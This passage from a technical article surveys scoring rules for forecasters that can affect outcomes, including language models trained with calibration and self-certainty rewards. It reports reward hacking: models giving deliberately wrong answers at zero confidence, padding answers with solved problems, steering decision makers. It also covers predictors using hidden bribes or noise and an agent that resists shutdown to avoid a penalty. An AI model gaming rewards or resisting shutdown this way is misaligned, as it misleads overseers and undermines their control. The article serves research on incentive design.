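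Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave this example in 2010 and proved that no symmetric scoring rule avoids the problem when one forecaster advises a decision maker who always takes the action with the most attractive forecast. Boeken and colleagues proved a result for audiences that may react in any way, including those that choose the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are nearly honest. With such an audience, an ordinary proper rule can reward false forecasts even about the action that people take.

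Chen, Kash and colleagues found a way out in 2011, provided that the decision maker is willing to choose at random. The company funds the better-looking project 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the choice it made. The probabilities then cancel:

0.99 × S(A)/0.99 + 0.01 × S(B)/0.01 = S(A) + S(B)

The forecaster expects a total score of −1.255 for honest forecasts, whichever project the company favours. Understating A's chances as 20% lowers the expected total to −1.479. Funding a mediocre project one time in a hundred may be an acceptable way to encourage honest forecasts. But the method requires a positive probability for every action under consideration, including catastrophic ones, and it stops working if the forecaster doubts that anyone would carry them out.

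### Paying for good results

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2020) took a different route, in which the expert recommends an action and gets a payment that depends on how useful the result turns out to be. Let u be the value of the result to the decision maker, and v the expert's estimate of that value. A payment that rewards both a good recommendation and an honest estimate is

g(v) + g′(v)(u − v)

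where g is strictly convex and increasing. This is the tangent formula again, with value in place of probability. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and g(v) = v², the expert expects 0.25 from recommending project A and 0.0625 from recommending B. It has no reason to hide the better project. But the payment depends on the forecast only through v, so the decision maker learns which action is best and what it is worth on average, and gets no incentive-backed forecast of anything else.

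The same idea applies to a forecaster that can itself act, a problem Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009). A rule is principal-aligned if the forecaster can't gain by making things worse for the principal, the person paying for the forecast.

Such a rule is easy to write down when there are two outcomes. In the warehouse example, the reference predictor gave a 1% chance of the building burning down. If p is the probability that the warehouse survives, the rule with G(p) = p² from the two-headed coin example works here too. The forecaster expects a score of 0.98 if it leaves the warehouse alone, 1 if it makes the building fireproof, and 0 if it predicts a fire and starts one. Under the earlier rule, which subtracted the reference predictor's log score, predicting and starting the fire scored 4.6.

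With three or more outcomes, full alignment is incompatible with strict propriety. Suppose the outcomes are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 to the principal, who therefore values a certain 0.5 as much as an even chance of 0 or 1. If the forecaster expected a higher score in one of these situations, it would give up a little of the principal's utility to reach it. G must therefore be equal in both situations and in every mixture of them, so it is linear between them. The forecaster then loses no expected score by reporting an even chance of 0 or 1 when it knows the outcome will be 0.5.

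Boeken and colleagues recover most of this loss by rewarding the forecaster with the decision maker's utility plus a strictly proper score multiplied by a small constant, Δ. The utility and the score must both lie between 0 and 1, and Δ must be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions. In the example of the two projects, that difference is 0.25, so Δ can be 0.2.

| Forecasts for A and B | Project funded | Expected utility | Expected Brier score | Utility + 0.2 × Brier |
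|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.650 |
| 20%, 25% | B | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.413 |
| 90%, 25% | A | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.618 |

A forecaster paid only by the Brier score would do best in the second row, in which the company funds the worse project. A forecaster paid only by utility would do equally well in the first row and the third, where the forecaster wildly exaggerates A's chances. The combined payment is highest for the honest forecast.

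The decision maker may not know how far apart the actions are in value, but the loss is limited if they are closer than assumed. If the company also has a safe option C, worth 0.46 with a certain outcome, C earns the forecaster 0.46 + 0.2 = 0.66, slightly more than project A. The forecaster therefore understates A's value and the company takes C, losing 0.04. The company can't lose more than Δ this way, because the accuracy bonus can't rise by more than Δ.

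Utility must still be measured. Hudson objects that people find it hard to specify what they want across all possible outcomes. A designer who could do so might as well train a system to bring it about. The alternative is to let the decision maker judge the result afterwards, but *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a forum post accompanying Hudson's paper, warns that this would encourage bribery and threats.

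### Scoring two outcomes together

Boeken and colleagues also propose a payment that leaves out the decision maker's utility. It estimates only the loss from misreporting and omits the part of the expected score that depends on how predictable the outcome is.

Their estimator for the Brier score works with any number of repetitions from two upwards. With two it reduces to something very simple. A forecaster gives the probability p to an event, and the event then has two independent chances to happen, with results y₁ and y₂. The forecaster pays a penalty of

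(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)

Because the two results are independent, the expected penalty is (q − p) × (q − p), or (q − p)². An honest forecaster therefore expects a penalty of zero whether the event is a coin flip or a certainty. The earlier theorem, which used the convexity of G to show that no strictly proper rule could do this, covers only rules that score one outcome at a time.

If two similar banks face the same published forecast and their depositors act independently, the newspaper's AI expects a penalty of zero for reporting 10%, 60% or 90%, and a positive penalty for anything else. It therefore has no reason to exaggerate or to prefer a confident forecast. In the example of the two projects, the AI neither gains nor loses by getting B funded, so the company still can't be sure of finding the better project.

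People often want forecasts of events that happen only once. If the forecaster can act, it also matters a great deal whether the results are independent. Suppose it makes exactly one of the two banks fail and reports 50% for each. The errors are then ½ and −½, and the penalty is −0.25, which is a reward. By linking the outcomes, the forecaster does better than any honest forecaster of independent events.

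### Two predictors and one decision

Hudson keeps ordinary one-off outcomes and adds a second forecaster. Both give forecasts for every action, and each one's score for the chosen action is its own proper score minus its rival's:

S₁ = S(p₁, q) − S(p₂, q)

Under the log score this equals KL(q‖p₂) − KL(q‖p₁), as it did when the designer subtracted the score of a fixed reference predictor. The fixed reference gave the forecaster a reason to bring about outcomes to which the reference had assigned low probability. A rival that knows and reports the true probabilities for every action removes that incentive, because KL(q‖p₂) is then zero whichever action the decision maker takes, and the first predictor can do no better than match the rival.

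When the two forecasts disagree, the decision maker in Hudson's main theorem follows an optimistic rule, judging each action by the more favourable forecast and then taking the action that looks best. The table applies this rule to projects A and B.

| First predictor's forecasts for A and B | Second predictor's forecasts | Project funded | First predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | 0 |
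| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | −0.223 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | B | 0 |
| 50%, 25% | 20%, 25% | A | 0.223 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% | B | 0 |
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 60% | B | 0.253 |

If only one predictor understates A's chances, the company funds A anyway and that predictor scores worse for lying. If both understate them, either can gain 0.223 by telling the truth about A. If both overstate B's chances, either can gain 0.253 by telling the truth about B, since the other's exaggeration still gets B funded. So these joint lies are not equilibria, because in an equilibrium neither predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts.

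Hudson proves this in general for two or more predictors. Honest forecasting is always an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action they would take if they knew the truth, and all predictors forecast honestly about that action. The proof relies on a lemma that every predictor's expected score in equilibrium is zero. With two predictors, this follows because each can guarantee itself a score of zero by copying the other, and the two scores always sum to zero.

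Predictors can still be wrong, within limits, about actions nobody takes. Suppose one predictor gives B a 1% chance. The other can forecast 51%, which gets B funded. That forecast is also wrong, but it scores 0.455 higher than the 1% forecast. In this example, no equilibrium includes a forecast for B below about 8%.

A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose among them at random. Unlike the method with one forecaster, this one allows them to leave out any action they would never take. Another rule in the paper always picks an action that the forecasters disagree about. In theory, this rewards honesty about every action, but even slight errors in the forecasts make the choice of action random.

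The method prevents steering entirely only if the list of actions is detailed. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without specifying what to order, so a predictor could still influence the choice of dish. Adding dishes makes the list longer, but a search that repeatedly halves the list needs about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

### When the rivals know different things

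The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Hudson shows that the company can also safely average the forecasts of two equally informed predictors. Suppose instead that one predictor knows the true probabilities, while the other knows nothing and always says 50%. The informed predictor gains nothing over its rival if the company funds project A, where 50% is correct, but gains 0.131 if the company funds B. By reporting 20% for A, it lowers A's average to 35%, below B's 37.5%, so the company funds B.

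The accompanying post suggests using two copies of one model, so that both have the same information. This works if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed. If a copy instead expects the other to match its forecast, it expects a score of zero whatever it forecasts, and has no incentive to be accurate. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that works when predictors have private information, and came to doubt that one exists.

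Hudson's experiments used an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The simulated decision maker tended to choose the actions that looked best. The models learned from the log score, and the gradient deliberately included the effect of their forecasts on the decision, so that steering would be easy to learn.

Models trained alone did learn to steer the decision maker. They became the most accurate of all about the action the decision maker took, but their accuracy over all eight actions first rose and then fell sharply. The decision maker's utility stopped improving when that accuracy began to fall. The problem was self-reinforcing, since a model that forecast an action badly could score better by steering the decision maker away from it, and then had fewer chances to learn about that action. Models trained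 against a copy of themselves kept improving on both measures of accuracy, and the decision maker's utility kept improving too.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. Training against an identical copy worked about as well as a stop-gradient, since the two methods make nearly the same adjustments. Adding random disturbances that made the two copies disagree removed the steering faster and more thoroughly. Hudson guesses that the disagreement led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. The results also held when Hudson switched to the Brier score, averaged the forecasts or added more predictors.

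The similarity to the stop-gradient makes it hard to credit the competition itself with much of this success. These models learned by gradient descent, so cutting the gradient was enough to remove their incentive to steer. The theory is meant for systems that deliberately search for high-scoring forecasts, and Hudson accepts that experiments on current models provide only limited evidence about such systems.

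### Sabotaging a rival

A reader of the post asked whether competing predictors might try to make the world harder to predict. Hudson replied that this would hurt all of them equally and so cancel out, just as making the world easier to predict does.

The same reader then supposed that the predictors can act as well as forecast. If everyone expects Bob to win an election, one predictor could bribe him to drop out and then predict that Alice will win. A rival that doesn't know of the bribe is no better than a fixed reference predictor. If the rival gives Bob 90% and Alice 10%, a predictor gains 0.105 by making Bob's victory certain and 2.303 by making Alice's victory certain.

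Hudson agreed that predictors with this kind of influence would use it to make their forecasts more accurate, but replied that a purely predictive model can only predict by default. The theorem therefore offers no protection against an agent that can act, unless the agent's rival sees everything it does. If the rival learns of the bribe, it also forecasts Alice's victory and the gain disappears, so the scoring specifically rewards interference that stays hidden.

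When a predictor is scored against a rival, adding noise to events doesn't necessarily affect both scores equally. The predictor could take an event that everyone expects, such as a train leaving on time, and make it depend on a fair coin flip that only it can see. The rival's best forecast is then 50%, so it falls behind by 0.693 per train under the natural-log score. The trains also become less predictable for everyone else.

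The same contest can arise inside a single Bayesian forecaster. After an observation e, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis ν by ν(e)/ξ(e), where ξ is the forecast of the whole mixture. The logarithm of the weight therefore changes by

ln ν(e) − ln ξ(e)

which is a log score relative to the other hypotheses. Suppose the mixture consists of two equally weighted hypotheses that both give 99% to each day's normal events. The mixture scores −0.010 a day, and the weights don't move. Now suppose that one hypothesis can affect the world, perhaps because engineers read a log of its predictions and react to them. If this brings about an event to which it gave 90% and the other gave 10%, its weight rises from 50% to 90%. The mixture gave the event 50%, so its own score for the day falls to −0.693.

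This pattern is called evolving to extinction, by analogy with natural selection, which favours animals that outcompete others of their species even when this harms the species as a whole. The hypothesis needs no plan or goal, because Bayes' rule gives more weight to whatever predicted better than its competitors. It does need a way to influence events, and its predictions must happen to match what they cause. This is unlikely in a small model with a fixed set of hypotheses, but a mixture over all computer programs, like the one AIXI uses, contains such hypotheses from the start.

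## Language models rewarded with scoring rules

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first pre-train it on a huge body of existing text, adjusting the network to raise the log score of its predictions of the next token. They then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text and is rewarded for it. A designer can use a scoring rule as the reward in this second stage too, but the model is then scored on text it wrote itself.

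### Fixed text and self-written text

In pre-training, the tokens follow a distribution q that the model can't affect, because people wrote the text beforehand. If the model predicts p, its expected log score is −H(q) − KL(q‖p). Training can shrink the KL divergence but not H(q), the entropy of the text. If "tomorrow will be" is followed by "wet" 70% of the time in the training text and by "dry" the rest, the model scores best by giving the two words probabilities of 70% and 30%.

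Now suppose the designer rewards the same model with the log probability of text it writes itself. The tokens follow p, the model's own distribution, so the expected reward is

Σ p(x) ln p(x) = −H(p)

The KL divergence is zero because a model's forecast of its own writing is accurate by construction, so the score can improve only if entropy falls. In the terms used for performative prediction, f(p) = p, so every forecast is a fixed point, and the best ones give a single outcome probability 1. A model that starts at 70% "wet" scores −0.357 when it writes "wet" and −1.204 when it writes "dry", whatever the weather, so training makes "wet" more frequent until the model writes nothing else and scores 0. If it had started at 30% "wet", it would have ended up always writing "dry".

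In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a more general argument, using this reward divided by the length of the text. To a first approximation, a training step lowers the model's entropy in proportion to the covariance between a text's log probability and its reward. When the reward is the log probability, this covariance is almost always positive, so entropy falls. Their proof assumes an idealised model that stores a separate number for every choice. No real network does this, but their experiments show the same fall in entropy.

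Text written by one language model ends up on the internet and in the training data of later models, and it may be easy for them to predict. But the first model's own training doesn't reward it for this. An incentive to write predictable text would require an outer process that selected models partly for their effect on later data, like the population-based training that Krueger's group tested.

### Acting to make predictions true

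Many language models can now run programs and send messages, so their tokens have consequences, which the models then receive as further input. On one view, such a model is still only a predictor, which acts to keep its predictions true and needs no reward or utility function. An action, on this view, is a prediction that comes true because the model makes it, such as the prediction that it will open a certain file. A goal is an outcome that the model expects and that depends on its actions.

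Supporters of the view point to models that recognise a safety test as artificial and misbehave anyway. This is odd if the model has stable preferences about how it looks to the testers, but less odd if it is continuing the story in whatever way seems most coherent and misbehaviour seems to fit the story.

There are good reasons to doubt that a pre-trained language model is a surprise minimiser, the kind of agent that ought to sit in a dark room, as the strongest form of the view implies. Everything after the marker that ends a text is perfectly predictable, so a model that acted to make its own predictions easy would write the marker at once. Pre-training penalises this, because a model that gives the marker more probability than it has in real text gets a lower log score. The same is true of any other word that would make the rest of the text simpler. When a program samples from a well-trained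 model, the result is about as varied as the text the model learned from, with "wet" appearing 70% of the time, whereas a surprise minimiser would write "wet" every time.

The other difficulty is that this kind of explanation fits any behaviour, an objection Sun and Firestone raised about predictive processing. Something else, such as the training text, the prompt or a later reward, has to determine whether the model predicts that it will open the file or delete it. Supporters accept that the view has no full mathematical model yet and does not easily explain long-term goals that look unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

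So the view may fairly describe the coherence of a model's behaviour, but it doesn't imply that a pre-trained model has an incentive to simplify its surroundings. Reinforcement learning with a badly chosen score can create that incentive.

### The deliberately wrong answer

Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is 5% sure of an answer loses nothing by giving it with full confidence, and this kind of training tends to make models overconfident. The natural remedy is to have the model state its confidence along with its answer and to score the confidence with a proper scoring rule.

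When a language model writes the answer as well as stating its confidence, a proper score used alone can reward it for giving a deliberately wrong answer. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, and let G(p) be the expected score for reporting p honestly. The model's choice of answer determines p, and G(p) is highest when p is 0 or 1. On a hard question no available answer has a p near 1, but the model can always easily find one with a p of 0. It can give an answer it knows is wrong, such as "banana", state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle could do the same by naming a value that was certain not to occur.

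In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model they had trained to answer questions correctly and continued training it with the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its calibration was perfect because none of these answers were correct.

### How much to pay for being right

Suppose the designer adds a reward of w for a correct answer. A model that states its confidence honestly then expects

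w·p + G(p)

This must rise with p from 0 to 1, or the model will sometimes get a higher expected reward for a worse answer than for a better one. So its slope, w + G′(p), must never be negative. Since G is convex, the slope is lowest at p = 0, so the designer only needs to check that w + G′(0) ≥ 0.

Write the Brier score as a penalty, −(p − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer. Then G(p) = p² − p, with a slope of 2p − 1, which is −1 at its lowest. A reward of w = 1 is just enough, and the total becomes

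p + p² − p = p²

With a smaller w, the total is p² − (1 − w)p, which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 1 − w. At w = 0.5, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0, which is higher than the total for an answer with a nonzero but less than 50% chance of being right.

For the log score, G′(p) = ln [p / (1 − p)], which falls without limit as p approaches 0. The total therefore falls at first as p rises from 0, however large the finite reward w for correctness. The table shows an honest model's expected total under each rule, with and without a reward of 1 for being right.

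| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Brier, w = 1 | Log alone | Log, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.56 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.19 |
| 65% | −0.23 | 0.42 | −0.65 | 0.00 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | −0.33 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores better than any answer that is less than about 65% likely to be right. Many of the questions for which a stated confidence would be useful have answers below that threshold.

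A larger w shrinks the problem quickly, though. The threshold is about 31% at w = 2, 1.8% at w = 5, and roughly one in 8,000 at w = 10, which a designer could accept. In theory, an honest confidence remains the best report at any w, but as w grows, the confidence accounts for less of the variation in the reward, so honest reporting may take longer to learn in practice. The alternative is to limit the range of confidences that the score distinguishes. If it treats confidences below 0.1% as 0.1% and those above 99.9% as 99.9%, the steepest slope is ln 999, so a w of about 6.9 is enough.

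The Brier score with w = 1 is the rule with G(p) = p² from the two-headed coin example, with a correct answer in place of heads. The asymmetry was a problem in that example, but here the designer wants the model to prefer that its answer is correct, because the best way for it to raise its chance of being right is normally to give a better answer. However, the score depends on whether the marker accepts the answer, so fooling the marker would earn the same score.

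### Testing the combined reward

Damani and colleagues prove the same condition for proper rules in general and call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They show that the best confidence for any answer is the true probability that it is right, and that among answers with honest confidences, the best is the one most likely to be right. Their theorem describes the best possible policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

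For the main experiments, the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The model had to reason, give an answer, analyse what might be wrong with it and state a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained it on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one of the two useful ones from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often could not know the answer.

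The main measure is expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into ten groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. The table gives results on HotpotQA and on six datasets that the model hadn't trained on.

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
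|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness and log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

Adding the Brier score to the reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and removed nearly all the miscalibration. The model trained only on correctness gave almost all its answers a confidence above 90%. On the other datasets, when its stated confidence was 80% to 90%, it was right only about 30% of the time. Prompting that model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

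The pattern was similar in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, the model scored 72.9% with the correctness reward and 72.7% with the combined one, while its calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, also kept their accuracy, though Qwen3-8B's calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. Errors on unfamiliar datasets remained large in absolute terms. On different attempts at the same question, the trained model sometimes gave several contradictory answers with confidences that added up to well over 100%.

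A simpler scheme gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and ½ for declining to answer. This sets the zero point by hand, so the model should decline whenever it is less than 50% sure. Damani and colleagues found that the scheme kept accuracy at 62.1% but left a calibration error of 0.31. The reward only trains the model to judge which side of 50% its confidence is on, so the model never learns to distinguish 60% from 95%.

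### When the log score leads to collapse

By the earlier calculation, the log score with w = 1 should have encouraged wrong answers on many HotpotQA questions, yet the model trained that way still got 59.5% right. Damani and colleagues did see accuracy collapse in a simpler task, where the model saw between zero and five past picks from a hidden distribution over five options and had to guess the next one. The prompt said the model could answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. With the log score, the model soon gave that answer to nearly every question, and its accuracy fell to zero. With the Brier score, it kept guessing, was right 34.4% of the time, and had a calibration error of 0.02.

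Few guesses in that task can be 65% likely to be right, so the theory predicts the collapse. But the prompt also told the model the winning answer. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes tries, and a model trained to answer questions from paragraphs may rarely try an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model, and suspect that larger models are more likely to exploit rewards for calibration alone.

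The HotpotQA result is also a little less reassuring than it looks, because the test questions came with both useful paragraphs. If the model had learned to give up only when paragraphs were missing, the accuracy figure might not show it. However, on the six other datasets, some of them very hard, the model trained with the scoring rule had almost the same accuracy as the model trained only on correctness.

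### Scoring the confidence and freezing the answer

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) uses the log score in a way that doesn't depend on w. It splits each training example into two steps. The model first writes an answer, which training then treats as part of the question. It next writes a confidence, and the log score adjusts only that part of the output. In this second step the model is again like a weather forecaster, because nothing it writes can change whether the answer is right.

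They asked for confidences as whole numbers from 0 to 10. A wrong answer with a confidence of 10 would score minus infinity, so they replaced probabilities of 0 and 100% with 0.1% and 99.9% and left the rest of the scale unchanged. This made the worst possible score −6.9, before they rescaled the rewards to run from −1 to 1. The penalty for a wrong 10 is still severe, so a model that maximises this reward should say 10 instead of 9 only when it is more than about 97.8% sure.

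They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A model can have zero calibration error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, for example if it gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. So they also measured how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. This rose from 59% to 86%, where 50% would be chance. A separate classifier that used the model's internal activity was about as well calibrated but reached only 82% on this second measure.

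The improvement carried over to some new subjects better than others. On medical exam questions, the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 without further training. On common-sense questions, it stayed at about 0.29, although the confidences separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

Damani and colleagues tried a similar method, applying the Brier score only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, whereas applying the score to the whole output had reduced it to zero. The calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that a model already trained only for correctness may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers each improve the other.

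Freezing the answer works like the stop-gradient described in the last section and has a similar weakness. The same network produces both the answer and the confidence, so adjusting it to improve the confidence can accidentally change the answer. Accuracy hardly changed in these experiments. But a developer who trained ten such models and kept the one with the best log score would be selecting for answers that are easy to judge, including bad ones.

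A reward can also look like a calibration reward without being a proper score. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) adds a bonus of αk for a correct answer and subtracts βk for a wrong one, where k is a measure of confidence between 0 and 1 that the method computes from the model's entropy. If the model is right with probability p, it expects

k [αp − β(1 − p)]

from this part of the reward. The expression is a straight line in k. With α = β, the model does best with k as high as possible whenever p is above 50%, and as low as possible whenever p is below it. Someone who believes 55% should act certain. It does punish confident mistakes, but it has the same fault as the rule that tempted Skylar to claim certain sunshine.

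### Paying a model for its own confidence

All these methods need a known right answer. In 2025 several groups removed that requirement and rewarded models for being confident. The idea has some basis, because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. Suppose a model samples its answers to 100 mathematics questions. On 60 of them, it gives the right answer a probability of 60%. On the other 40, it gives 60% to one particular wrong answer and 40% to the right one. It gets 52 right on average. If training makes it always choose its most probable answer, it gets 60 right without learning any mathematics, but its answers no longer show any uncertainty about the other 40.

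Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a reward called self-certainty, which is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's distribution, averaged over every token in the response. For a choice between two words, a 50/50 split scores 0, a 90/10 split 0.51 and a 99/1 split 1.61, and the score has no upper limit. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems and compared it with a copy trained on the correct answers.

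| Test | Original model | Trained on correct answers | Trained on self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting what code does) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

The model came close to the supervised model in mathematics and beat it in programming, which neither had been trained on. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding low entropy improved performance across three model families. Low entropy near the end of the response, particularly in the final answer, correlated most strongly with correctness.

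Zhang and colleagues trained for longer and got a less favourable result. They compared self-certainty, negative entropy and the log probability of the model's own text. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 for some of their runs. "Collapsed" means that training had broken down, typically with responses suddenly becoming much shorter.

| Model and reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
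| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, negative entropy | 52.4% | 54.0% | collapsed | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B, own log probability | 52.4% | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, own log probability | 63.6% | 57.9% | 53.4% | collapsed |
| Qwen3-1.7B, own log probability | 58.7% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, negative entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 78.8% |
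| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, own log probability | 53.2% | 61.9% | 63.7% | 66.5% |

Not every run declined. The mathematics-specialised model in the last row kept improving, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its strong background knowledge prevented a decline. Qwen3-4B also improved greatly on this test, but on the much harder AIME 2025 its score in the same run rose from 50.0% to 61.5% and then fell to 30.8%. AIME 2025 is so small that each question is worth nearly four points. The decline of Qwen2.5-3B under self-certainty is harder to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' results, since both groups used the same model and training problems, with nearly the same settings.

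The early gains seem to owe little to better reasoning. Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to 496 of the MATH500 questions by whether they were right and whether they followed the required format. In the first 20 steps, badly formatted answers fell from 67 to 3, so the number that were both right and well formatted rose from 260 to 288. But the number of right answers in any format went from 291 to 289. By step 40 it was down to 261. (Their text gives 235, which according to their own breakdown is the number of wrong answers.)

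They also counted words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to appear where a model reconsiders. Entropy is high at these points because the argument could go several ways, so a reward for low entropy discourages such words. In Qwen3-1.7B their frequency fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps. At first this helped, since the untrained model often reached the right answer and then kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. Later the model failed to check its work when it needed to. In one example it made a mistake collecting the terms of a polynomial and gave the wrong remainder without rechecking.

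This also fits the poor results for "instruct" models, which are already trained to follow instructions. They start with lower entropy and write in the right format, so they have less of the harmless kind of uncertainty to lose. When Zhang and colleagues blended an instruct model with its original version in various proportions, the blends with higher starting entropy gained most from self-certainty training, and those closer to the instruct model gained little or nothing.

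Researchers have kept looking for internal rewards that keep working as training continues. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) both propose new ones and cite *No Free Lunch*.

The clearest case of a degenerate strategy comes from Zhao and colleagues' own checks. When the original, unchanged model scored the self-certainty of each response, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to finish its answer and then append a second problem that it had already solved. Responses suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The added text presumably raises the reward because the reward is an average. If 200 tokens of real work average a self-certainty of 10, and 600 tokens of familiar solution average 20, the whole response averages 17.5. This didn't happen during the run in which the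 model in training scored its own responses. But when Zhao and colleagues skipped the reward and adjusted the network directly to increase its self-certainty, it collapsed again.

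## Adding penalties to the utility function

A designer who has watched a model answer "banana" with a confidence of 0, or pad its answers with problems it has already solved, may want to keep the score and subtract something for each trick:

log score − fine for stopping − fine for sitting in the dark − …

Each penalty must outweigh what the agent gains from the degenerate strategy, and its definition must cover every version of that strategy. Making the penalty large enough is a matter of arithmetic, but defining it to cover every version is much harder.

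### How large a fine for stopping

An agent that stops forecasting avoids the surprisal of all its remaining forecasts. A one-off penalty K therefore deters it from stopping only if K exceeds the total surprisal it expects from those forecasts. For example, an agent that has to forecast rain for 100 days, each with a 70% chance of rain, expects a total surprisal of 61.1 nats, so it would accept a penalty of 50 rather than start forecasting.

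The designer seldom knows how unpredictable the agent's surroundings will be, so the penalty K has to be large enough for the worst case. Clipping the forecasts limits how bad that case can be. If the agent may not give any outcome a probability below 0.01, its surprisal can't exceed 4.6 per step, or 461 over 100 steps, so a K slightly above 461 is always enough. Without clipping, if the agent sees a picture of 100 random black or white pixels at each step, K has to be about 6,900 for 100 steps. A sharper camera would require a larger K, so no finite K covers every case.

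The fine must also be larger if the agent runs for longer, unless the designer discounts later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the clipped surprisals sum to at most 461, even if the agent runs forever.

Clipping damages the scoring rule, though. With two outcomes, the agent can only report probabilities between 1% and 99%, so it can't report a one-in-a-million risk as smaller than a one-in-a-hundred risk. More than 100 outcomes can't all have a probability of at least 1%, so the designer has to clip the score instead, treating any reported probability below 1% as 1%. This makes the score improper. If a thousand outcomes are equally likely, an honest forecast gives each 0.1% and always scores −4.605. The agent can raise its expected score to −4.568 by dividing all its probability equally among 37 outcomes and giving the other 963 zero.

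The designer also has to decide which ways of stopping trigger the penalty. If it applies only when the agent switches itself off, the agent can let its battery run down or provoke its operators into switching it off. A penalty that applies however the agent stops gives it a strong reason to resist its operators' attempts to switch it off. In Martin and colleagues' theory, death contributes nothing to an agent's expected reward, so the designer has to apply the penalty before the agent stops.

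### From one trick to the next

The table shows the expected totals for an agent that should be forecasting rain for 100 days, assuming the fine for stopping works. The third column adds a fine of 1 for every forecast with an entropy below 0.5. The last column instead adds a fine of 1 for every step on which the entropy of the observations is below 0.5.

| What the agent does | Log score alone | With a fine of 461 for stopping | Also fined for confident forecasts | Fined for dull observations instead |
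|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 0 | −461 | −461 | −461 |
| Sits in a dark room and predicts darkness | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Sits in a dark room and claims to be 80% sure of darkness | −22.3 | −22.3 | −22.3 | −122.3 |
| Watches a coin that lands heads 80% of the time | −50.0 | −50.0 | −50.0 | −50.0 |
| Forecasts the rain | −61.1 | −61.1 | −61.1 | −61.1 |

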